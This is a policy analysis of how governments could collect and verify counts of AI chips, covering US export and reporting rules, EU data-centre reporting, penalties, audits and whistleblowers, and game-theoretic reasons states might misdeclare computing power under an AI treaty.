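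Companies had reason to worry about confidentiality. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, forbids officials to publish such answers unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence. But the answers could still be stolen. Under the draft, firms would email their notices, and in 2023 hackers linked to China had broken into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

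President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Two months earlier, AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and no final version appears to have followed. The Act itself, not Biden's order, lets the President demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so a later administration could try again without new legislation as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

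### What the export rule of November 2026 collects

The reporting duties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since introduced concern exports. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced the rule in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly targets overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about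 760 H100s.

The reporting duties are a condition of two exemptions. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but a buyer with its headquarters in the United States is exempt if BIS receives a report. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar exemption for data centres whose only service to Chinese companies is running recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the report for shipments to the five countries. That will often be a chip company, server maker or distributor rather than the company that will own the chips.

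These reports cover every party to the transaction and its ultimate parent, the destination, and the product's name, classification and TPP, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The site does not mention quantity. If the form leaves it out, BIS could learn that an American cloud company is receiving a certain chip in Malaysia, but not whether it is receiving 800 or 80,000. Ordinary customs filings give quantities for goods that leave the United States, but many AI chips ship directly from factories in Asia.

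Even if the reports included quantities, they would cover shipments, not holdings. They would leave out chips that were in place before the rule and chips that stay in the United States, so an American firm that fills a data centre in Texas would not have to report those chips to BIS under this rule.

Two other export rules come closer to requiring a total, because each sets a limit as a percentage. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, offered large cloud companies easier exports if they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of a large middle group of countries. Checking that percentage requires knowing the total, so the companies would have had to account for their chips worldwide. The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) permits some sales to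 China but limits shipments of each product to half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. A seller that wants a licence therefore has to know how many units of that product it has shipped for US use, but not how many each customer still holds.

Three proposals in Congress would go further in regulating AI developers, but none appears to require a register of chips. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes provisions for a regulator within the Commerce Department, evaluations of models and powers to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow. To enforce such limits, officials would almost certainly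 have to ask how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but that is different from counting its chips.

### How firms answered earlier requests

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent the semiconductor industry a questionnaire. It asked chipmakers about their inventories, their unfilled orders, and the three largest customers for each product, including each customer's share of sales. Answers were voluntary and companies could mark them confidential, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would require answers if too few companies replied.

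TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, replied by the November deadline and said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also replied and, according to press reports, left out details about their customers. Commerce reported in January 2022 that it had received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. From these it learned that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply. Commerce does not seem to have forced anyone to provide the missing customer data.

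Nearly all the big producers took part, and Commerce got useful totals, but some withheld details of who had bought what, which would have helped most in building a chip register. They did so openly, which is better than inventing figures. The episode is weak evidence of how firms would answer a compulsory form, because no law required these answers, and TSMC and Samsung also had to consider their own governments, which had publicly supported their wish to protect customers.

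The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a Commission regulation of 2024 require yearly reports from data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 340 H100s on the consumption figures that Epoch AI uses, so the European threshold is some 300 times lower than the American order's. Operators report their installed power, energy and water use, floor area, and server and storage capacity, but not how many AI chips they have.

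The first reports were due in September 2024. About a third of the data centres required to report did so, according to a technical study published for the Commission in 2025. Some of the rest may not have known of the duty, because several member states had yet to write the directive into national law. Fear of exposure is a less convincing explanation, since the Commission keeps figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only aggregates. Operators can also keep trade secrets out of what they publish themselves, and sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The promise of confidentiality and the threat of fines were not enough to produce a full response. Germany's 2023 law set the maximum fine at €100,000, about the price of three H100s.

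The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing power they used in training and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, this figure counts only the operations used to train one model, so a developer could report it accurately without revealing whether it had 50,000 chips or a million.

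### What makes a false report costly

Under American law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its work, or conceals such a fact when they have a duty to disclose it, can go to prison for up to five years. Refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act carries at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that wanted to hide how many chips it had would therefore risk a lighter penalty by refusing to report than by lying, although a refusal would attract attention. For export reports, the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

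All these criminal penalties depend on proof of what somebody knew. Suppose a hyperscaler reports 117,000 chips when it has 120,000, and blames an inventory system that lost track of its spares. A prosecutor would need an email or a witness to show that the undercount was deliberate.

Making a senior officer sign the report helps with that problem. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their accounts personally, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. An executive who has to sign for a chip count has good reason to ask how the staff arrived at it. The signature probably does little without the liability. A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that drivers declared their mileage more honestly if they signed at the top of an insurance form, but the journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers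 found signs that someone had fabricated the data.

Audits work better when the firm does not choose the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the people who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could apply the same method to chip counts. The January 2026 rule on sales to China also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before export, but that test does not cover chips the buyer already owns.

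Collecting the same figure from several parties may be cheaper. The Future of Life Institute wanted chipmakers to report large sales, data centres to report the number and type of their chips, and buyers to report resales. Tax authorities rely heavily on this kind of matching. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of wage income, which employers also report, compared with 55% of income for which it receives little or no information from anyone else. Part of that gap arises because employers deduct tax from wages and cash businesses have more opportunity to hide money. Still, a buyer of Nvidia chips is more like the wage earner, since Nvidia has the invoices. For Google's TPUs, officials would have to turn to the companies that help Google produce them. BIS has already asked for information at that stage of the supply chain. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements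 Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a January 2025 rule involving quarterly reports related to chip designers' orders from factories.

Employees can reveal what none of these records contain. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. A firm would probably need purchasing staff, technicians and accountants to stay silent about a large false chip count, so rewarding informants could be effective.

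Current whistleblower laws do little for people who report a false chip count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, and a false chip count would usually be neither. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed similar payments for people who report export violations. A chip-reporting law would need its own protection for whistleblowers and preferably its own reward.

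### Subsidiaries, splitting and staff

The 2024 proposal applied to American companies "including foreign branches", but the definition did not mention subsidiaries, which, unlike branches, are legally separate from their parents. A hyperscaler could have argued that clusters owned by its Norwegian subsidiary were outside the rule. BIS might have answered that the parent possessed them in practice, and a court would have had to decide. Export controls avoid some of this difficulty because they apply to the chip wherever it goes. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule can bind a chip's later holders, even those that took no part in the original sale.

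Any per-cluster threshold also gives firms a reason to keep each cluster just below it. Under Biden's order, a company with three separate sites of 90,000 H100s would have had 270,000 chips and no cluster to report, at least if performance was counted at 16-bit precision. BIS's draft dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so sites connected by fast enough links would have counted as one cluster. But it also raised the minimum speed of those links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have made it easier for a firm to keep its sites legally separate.

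The November rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster has already advised operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would combine them, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and separation may make the rule easier to follow. But firms will also design their networks around a legal definition if enough money depends on it. Requiring a company to report its total computing power, as well as its large clusters, would remove most of the benefit of splitting those clusters.

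Agencies also need staff to check the reports they receive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) noted that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries newly subject to licensing are in that region, and BIS expects the rule to add about 970 reports a year. An analyst in Washington can read that many, but someone has to travel to Malaysia to see whether the chips are there. The 2024 proposal would have been more manageable, with 15 companies filing about 60 notices a year in total.

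### Whether the reports are worth the trouble

In January 2025 the White House described the requirements of Biden's order as unnecessarily burdensome and a threat to American leadership in AI. BIS had estimated that complying with its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. These companies' clusters would each have cost around $3 billion or more.

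Official estimates of how long reporting will take can be far too low. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres also use large amounts of power, to report their electricity use, and estimated that each reply would take half an hour. An industry group and the mining company Riot sued, arguing among other things that the work would take much longer. After a judge temporarily blocked the survey, the agency abandoned it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Firms could make a similar complaint about the estimate in the November 2026 rule. BIS expects the additional reports to take 440 hours a year in total, or about 27 minutes each, but an exporter may need far longer to trace a customer's ultimate parent.

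A chip count should nevertheless be one of the easier things to report, because a company that owns $3 billion of chips already tracks them for its accounts and its insurers. Most of the work of complying with the 2024 proposal would probably have come from its questions about models, such as their safety tests and security. The critics have a stronger case when they doubt how much the government would learn. The proposal would have covered a handful of well-known companies and some of the most conspicuous data centres, and outsiders were already estimating their chip holdings from public information.

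Supporters can answer that an estimate with a wide range cannot replace a figure that a company can be prosecuted for falsifying. The Future of Life Institute wanted a registry of the individual chips in large clusters, so that BIS would know where they were and who had them. Its proposal would have cost firms more than the one BIS drafted, but it would also have given the government much more information. A company-wide count by chip type, which officials could compare with manufacturers' sales, would supply most of that information for little extra work. Spies would also have more reason to steal it, so the case for collecting it depends on whether the government can keep it secret.

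## Why a state might understate or overstate its computing power

A state that falsifies its chip count is harder to prosecute than a company that does so. Whether a state declares its chips truthfully depends largely on how it expects its rivals to respond to the figure. Political scientists and economists studied this problem long before AI, mostly for armies and nuclear weapons, and much of their reasoning applies to chips.

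### Why rivals do not believe each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting and a settlement would avoid the loss. For example, two states might be dividing $100, where the winner of a war would take everything and fighting would cost each side $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

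Fearon argued that the two states often can't resolve this disagreement by telling each other how strong they are, because each has private information about its strength and reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. In the model, when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, its rival demands just as much whatever the state announces. If one statement led to better terms, strong and weak states would both make it, and the rival would learn nothing. A statement becomes informative if a weaker state would lose too much by making it, or if the two sides deal with each other often enough to care about their reputations.

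Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was better than it looked, and revealing its war plans would have made Japan less likely to win.

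A chip declaration that nobody can check is the same kind of announcement, since a state gives up nothing by making it. The argument is weaker where outsiders can already estimate the holdings, as they can for the American hyperscalers. It is strongest for chips that outsiders can't see, which are also the ones a verifier most needs to know about.

### Deliberate silence

A state can also refuse to give a figure. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons, an effort that may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who are assumed never to make a mistake. The big power may be a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that attacks regardless, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks its target is probably unarmed.

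The inspectors' findings matter mainly to the opportunist. If inspectors reveal everything, the opportunist attacks the small powers that turn out to be unarmed, so small powers have a strong reason to arm. If nobody admits inspectors, the opportunist may hold back in case its target is armed, so an unarmed state gets some protection without paying for weapons. Inspections therefore lead to more weapons under some conditions.

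States may be able to stay silent, unlike the five firms competing for investors. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power that proves it is armed may convince the big power that its leader is dangerous, perhaps someone who would share weapons with terrorists, and so provoke it to attack. The model has one stable outcome in which small powers always reveal their capabilities and another in which they never do. This suggests that a treaty could help partly by making everyone expect disclosure.

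Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he deliberately left some doubt because he thought the truth would embolden Iraq's enemies. The doubt did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a nation with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the nation is weak and another inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is becoming strong, so revealing its strength clearly could provoke either of them.

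These models fit chips only loosely, because a data centre doesn't deter an invasion the way a nuclear weapon does. But a state that will soon have to reveal a small stock of chips still has a reason to enlarge it first.

### A leader's figure

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examined when states in a long peacetime rivalry reveal secret military capabilities. Revealing one can bring political advantage, but it may also help the rival find a defence. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said the choice depends mostly on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how quickly the rival could fix the weakness that the capability exploits.

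Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States hid how well it could do this, because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and expected that the Soviets could easily counter the tracking if they learned of it. The Soviets found out anyway from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy. By the 1980s American officials believed that Soviet industry would struggle to build quieter submarines, and admirals spoke openly to Congress about their advantage. A former official said the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" and convince them it was too high to climb.

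A leader in AI could usually reveal its total computing power with little risk, because a rival would need years to build the factories to match it. Revealing the location of a secret cluster is riskier, because a rival could respond within weeks by sabotaging it or demanding an inspection. A leader might therefore declare an impressive total but leave out particular sites.

A state that wanted to advertise its lead would inflate its declared figure, for example by counting chips on order. The United States mostly seems to advertise its lead. At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Many such announcements are aimed at investors, so they are weak evidence of a government strategy, though there could be one. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how states can reveal or conceal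 information for strategic effect, such as making competitors spend money countering a capability they only partly understand. The danger is that a competitor builds more chips instead.

A state that was ahead in AI might understate its computing power to hide its lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. If so, a state close to developing it would want to hide its progress. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would add to this motive, because it allows "protective actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, with airstrikes as a last resort. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a state expecting its lead to become lasting and decisive would have no incentive to join a monitoring scheme, because joining would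 warn its rivals and weaken its advantage.

There is no public evidence that the United States hides commercial AI chips, and a large understatement would be difficult. Epoch AI's figures imply that five American hyperscalers held roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counted in 8-bit operations. Nobody would believe a declaration of 7 million. But a declaration 1% too low would omit 140,000 H100-equivalents and still fall well within the uncertainty of outside estimates.

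### A laggard's figure

A state that is behind and wants to hide its weakness would overstate its chips or refuse to declare them. Looking strong might discourage rivals from putting pressure on it and persuade them that their export controls have failed. Overstating might also get the state a larger allowance under an AI treaty, if the treaty based each state's limit on its existing stock. The Washington Naval Treaty set a precedent for this, since its 5:5:3 ratio for American, British and Japanese capital ships largely reflected the fleets those countries already had.

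China has published impressive computing figures that are difficult to convert into a number of chips. In October 2023 its ministries set a national target of 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations per second) by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. That share would equal about 106,000 H100s if the ministries counted 16-bit operations, but more than 1.5 million if they counted ordinary 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs far more slowly. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes China's navy similarly displaying destroyers that resemble American ones while keeping their technical details secret. China benefits politically from looking strong, and foreigners can't tell whether the ships are as good as they look.

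A laggard could also feign weakness by declaring fewer chips than it has, so that its rivals think it is further behind than it is. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) shows why this can help a state even though it usually means accepting a worse deal in negotiations. In the paper's model, a state that rejects its opponent's demand must decide whether to arm further before they fight, without knowing whether the opponent is strong or weak.

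Suppose a state can arm further at a cost equal to 10% of the value of what it and its opponent are fighting over. Doing so would cut a strong opponent's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, and a weak opponent's from 30% to 25%. Arming is then worthwhile against a strong opponent but not against a weak one. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is strong, arming is worthwhile when 20*q* + 5(1 − *q*) is greater than 10, or *q* is above one third. A strong opponent therefore does better in a war if it has kept the state's estimate of *q* below one third, because the state will not have armed further.

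Slantchev uses the model to explain China's intervention in Korea in 1950. In late November, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops faced more than 440,000 under UN command. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 into North Korea, under orders to hide by day and stand still if an aircraft appeared. Revealing them might have deterred the American advance, but hiding them let China take the UN forces by surprise, with devastating effect.

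For a state that is behind in AI, the equivalent of a rival arming would be a faster American build-up or tighter export controls. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were a generation behind. He may have been telling the truth, and three months later Huawei was promoting a three-year plan for new AI chips and very large clusters. Neither statement was a formal declaration of chip holdings, and a war 75 years ago is limited evidence about chips. Still, Chinese institutions have both displayed and concealed their strength, so a verifier should allow for both understatement and overstatement.

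A state could overstate some holdings and understate others in the same declaration. China might overstate its domestically made chips to suggest that export controls had failed, and leave out smuggled ones to protect the people who supplied them. If it invented 300,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and omitted the same amount of Nvidia chips, the national total would still be correct, and only the figures for each type of chip would be wrong.

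### What an undeclared stock is worth

The temptation to understate depends on what a state could do with the chips it left out. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Take a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

100,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That is about 300 times the limit. The same arithmetic gives the value of smaller stocks:

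| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of the limit | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3 | 29 days |
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15 | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 308 | 7 hours |

The 5,000 chips missing from the hyperscaler's list in Norway would therefore be enough to break the treaty in under a week. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The stock of 100,000 chips could do about 100 times as many operations.

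Whether this would give a state a decisive advantage is much less certain. The argument that it would assumes everyone else obeys the limit. The cheating state would then be the only one training larger models, and could keep improving them for as long as it went undetected. It might not even need to train them in one conspicuous building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If the larger models could do AI research themselves, a lead of a few months might grow quickly.

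But the calculation assumes that all the chips are used for a single successful run, whereas developers use much of their computing power for experiments. A secret project would also need researchers and data, and the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Once the project had a powerful model, it would have to divide its chips between running that model and training the next. If other states discovered the project, they could abandon the limit too. A stock of 100,000 chips is only about 2% of what Google alone held at the end of 2025, so the cheating state would have to turn its model into a lasting advantage before others put their much larger declared stocks back to use.

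Without a treaty, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.5% of the world's total and would hardly change the balance between the United States and China. They would matter more if a treaty made everyone else stop. The stricter the limit, and the better other states obey it, the more a state could gain from a small omission in its declaration.

### Chips that incriminate their holder

Some owners would want to leave their chips out of a declaration even if their government wanted an honest count. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips may have broken no Chinese law. But if American officials saw its declaration, the company could face American sanctions and lose its route for getting more chips, and its suppliers could face prosecution.

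Smuggled chips could make up a large share of China's computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they accounted for between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI estimated that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, while Chinese companies held roughly a million others. On Epoch AI's figures, a Chinese declaration that left out every smuggled chip could miss about a quarter to three fifths of the true total.

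The January 2026 rule that permits some sales to China has made it slightly easier to declare chips there truthfully. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that Nvidia's H200 and similar chips can now go to approved customers in return for a 25% payment to the United States. Owning H200s in China is therefore no longer evidence of smuggling in itself, and a national count of them would reveal smuggling only if it exceeded lawful sales. Serial numbers would reveal far more, because officials could compare them with Nvidia's sales records. Including them would make a declaration easiest to check, but also most dangerous for a holder of smuggled chips.

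An amnesty would address this. Holders who declared their chips by a deadline could keep them under monitoring, and the United States would promise not to punish them or use their declarations against their suppliers. To get chips into monitored sites, Scher and colleagues propose that governments could buy them, or let owners keep them and offer benefits such as subsidised electricity. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for small owners who move their chips into large data centres. But money alone would not help a company that fears sanctions.

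Between 2009 and 2018 the US Internal Revenue Service ran an amnesty that let Americans with secret foreign accounts pay their back taxes and a penalty, usually without facing prosecution. More than 56,000 people came forward and paid $11.1 billion. They had good reason to, because Swiss banks were starting to give the American authorities customers' names. A chip amnesty would similarly work best if holders thought that someone would find their chips anyway.

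A looser precedent comes from arms control. In 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency about secret nuclear experiments, including uranium enrichment. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The board was lenient after the fact, towards an American ally and over very small quantities, so China could not count on the same treatment.

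The main drawback of a chip amnesty is that it would let China keep computing power that export controls were supposed to deny it, perhaps more than a million H100-equivalents. It would also reward companies for breaking rules that their competitors obeyed. Smugglers might rush to bring in more chips before the deadline, or expect a second amnesty later. Limiting the amnesty to chips made before a date already past would prevent the rush, but people could still hope for another one.

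Chinese companies would also have to trust the American promise not to penalize them. A later president could withdraw it, as President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. American officials would have to choose between learning how the chips reached China and getting an accurate count, since few holders would come forward if they had to name their suppliers. The bargain seems worth making only as part of an agreement that limits what the chips can do, because otherwise the United States would give up its penalties for little more than a count of the chips.

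### When honesty pays

A state can suffer from secrecy if its rival assumes the worst. Suppose China has 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. An American planner who can't rule out Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million may prepare for that many, 1.1 million more than were smuggled. China would then face a faster American build-up and probably tighter export controls, so it would do better if it could prove the smaller number.

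A China with only 500,000 chips would have to prove it, because a China with 1.6 million would also like to declare 500,000. Fearon identified this problem, and it is why Harack and colleagues argue that states generally benefit from being better able to verify agreements. Without verification, two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still race, because neither can trust the other to hold back. New ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But the evidence that reassures a rival can also expose military secrets, which limits how much proof a state will want to give.

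A state has the most reason to reassure a rival that overestimates its chip holdings. A state with more chips than its rival suspects gains nothing by correcting the rival, at least while the rival keeps underestimating it. But if the overestimated states proved their holdings, the others might start to disclose theirs too, as the firms facing a regulator did.

A state can also declare in exchange for information about the other side. Daley considers a bargain in which the United States and China keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. The bargain makes sense if both expect development to continue, if the emergency spending needed to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of hiding, and if neither thinks that a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. Many people in both governments may suspect that it would, and their suspicion will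 probably grow if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

An exchange of chip counts would be less even than an exchange of warnings, because the United States would learn far more about China than China would learn in return. China can already learn a good deal about American chips from company accounts and Epoch AI's estimates, so it would mainly gain information about government computing and the roughly one quarter of Nvidia capacity that Epoch AI can't fully break down by owner. China would therefore probably want something extra, such as reliable access to foreign chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers members this access with a presumption of approval.

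Even a state that would gain from exchanging declarations may hesitate to propose it. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand political concessions. A government may also worry that the rival will see its figure and then declare nothing, or adjust its own figure in response. A simultaneous exchange would address the last two worries if each side had to fix its figure before seeing the other's.

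## How declarations could expose military and intelligence computing

Even if two states exchange true lists of their chips at the same moment, each list may reveal secret military and intelligence sites to the other state. A government might be willing to tell a rival how many chips its cloud companies own but not how many its intelligence agencies use. A state that does not intend to break an agreement could therefore have a reason to file a false declaration.

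### What a rival could learn from a true list

The register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would list the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips in every covered cluster. Outsiders already know much of this about large commercial data centres, but an entry for an intelligence agency's data centre could reveal a facility whose very existence is secret.

The number of chips an agency has limits how much data it can analyse. Amazon, which sells computing to the US government, expects agencies to use AI to detect threats in satellite images and sensor data. A rival that knew how many chips did this work could estimate how many images the agency can process in a day. Knowing how the chips are connected would also help the rival guess their use, because training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, whereas sorting separate images doesn't. If a site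 grew from 2,000 chips to 12,000 in one quarter, the rival could guess that a new programme had begun.

A register would also show how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. Daley warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise that power and where the bottlenecks are. The draft treaty's notice requirement would be particularly awkward, because a government preparing for war would have to announce 14 days in advance that it was moving commercial chips to a military site.

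Addresses in a declaration could help an attacker. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. Georgia Tech says the attack was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war, and that Iranian state media later threatened other American technology companies by name.

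Iran found these buildings without a chip register, so the attack is only weak evidence that a register would lead to more attacks. But an attacker with few missiles could use a register to choose the sites with the most chips, including some it hadn't known about.

### Secret computing inside commercial clouds

In the United States, the same companies supply both commercial computing and secret government computing. A treaty therefore can't easily cover the companies and leave military sites for a separate negotiation, as it could if the government kept all its secret computing in its own buildings.

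Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. Based on the power consumption figures Epoch AI uses, that capacity could run about 570,000 Nvidia B300 chips if no power went to other equipment. Amazon will spread the capacity over three groups of data centres, for top secret, secret, and sensitive but unclassified work, but does not say how much each group will get.

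In August 2026 AWS and Nvidia announced that they will install 100,000 GPUs for federal and national-security work, including classified work (Edwards 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). AWS will also add two million Nvidia GPUs to its worldwide network in 2027 and 2028. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has set up a cloud with AWS for secret weapons data and expects to use it for AI (NNSA 2026). Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, describes a similar service for private contractors and up to $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies.

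CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider, will run its AI cloud with the defence contractor Leidos inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon also wants to open its $9 billion cloud contract to companies beyond the four largest providers, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026).

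AWS keeps its government regions physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. An inspector in a commercial AWS data hall would therefore probably not see an intelligence agency's servers. But the secret and commercial chips have the same owner and often the same suppliers, so a declaration could still reveal how many chips are secret. If Amazon owned three million chips and declared every commercial site, for a total of 2.8 million, anyone who learned the company-wide total could infer that about 200,000 were at secret sites.

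These contracts also show that the American government doesn't keep every figure secret. It let two companies announce the 100,000 GPUs in a press release. The sensitive details are probably the addresses, the number of chips each agency gets, and how each agency uses them.

### A model of the trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Information that proves a state is complying can also help its rival in a conflict. In their model, state A fears that state B will arm. For chips, arming could mean building a secret stock for forbidden training.

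In each period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then secretly pay to arm, though the attempt may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and A has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, A may still detect it. Under an arms control deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return, until A learns that B has cheated.

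In the simplest deal B admits no inspectors, and A relies on national technical means, its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The values in this table are only illustrative. They are in units of one period's control over everything in dispute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth, compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
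| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A's intelligence detects an attempt | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| S | What the two states together gain from a deal, compared with having none | 1 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.05 |
| W | B's expected payoff from conflict once it has armed | W − V = 4 |
| V | B's expected payoff if the deal collapses before it has armed | |

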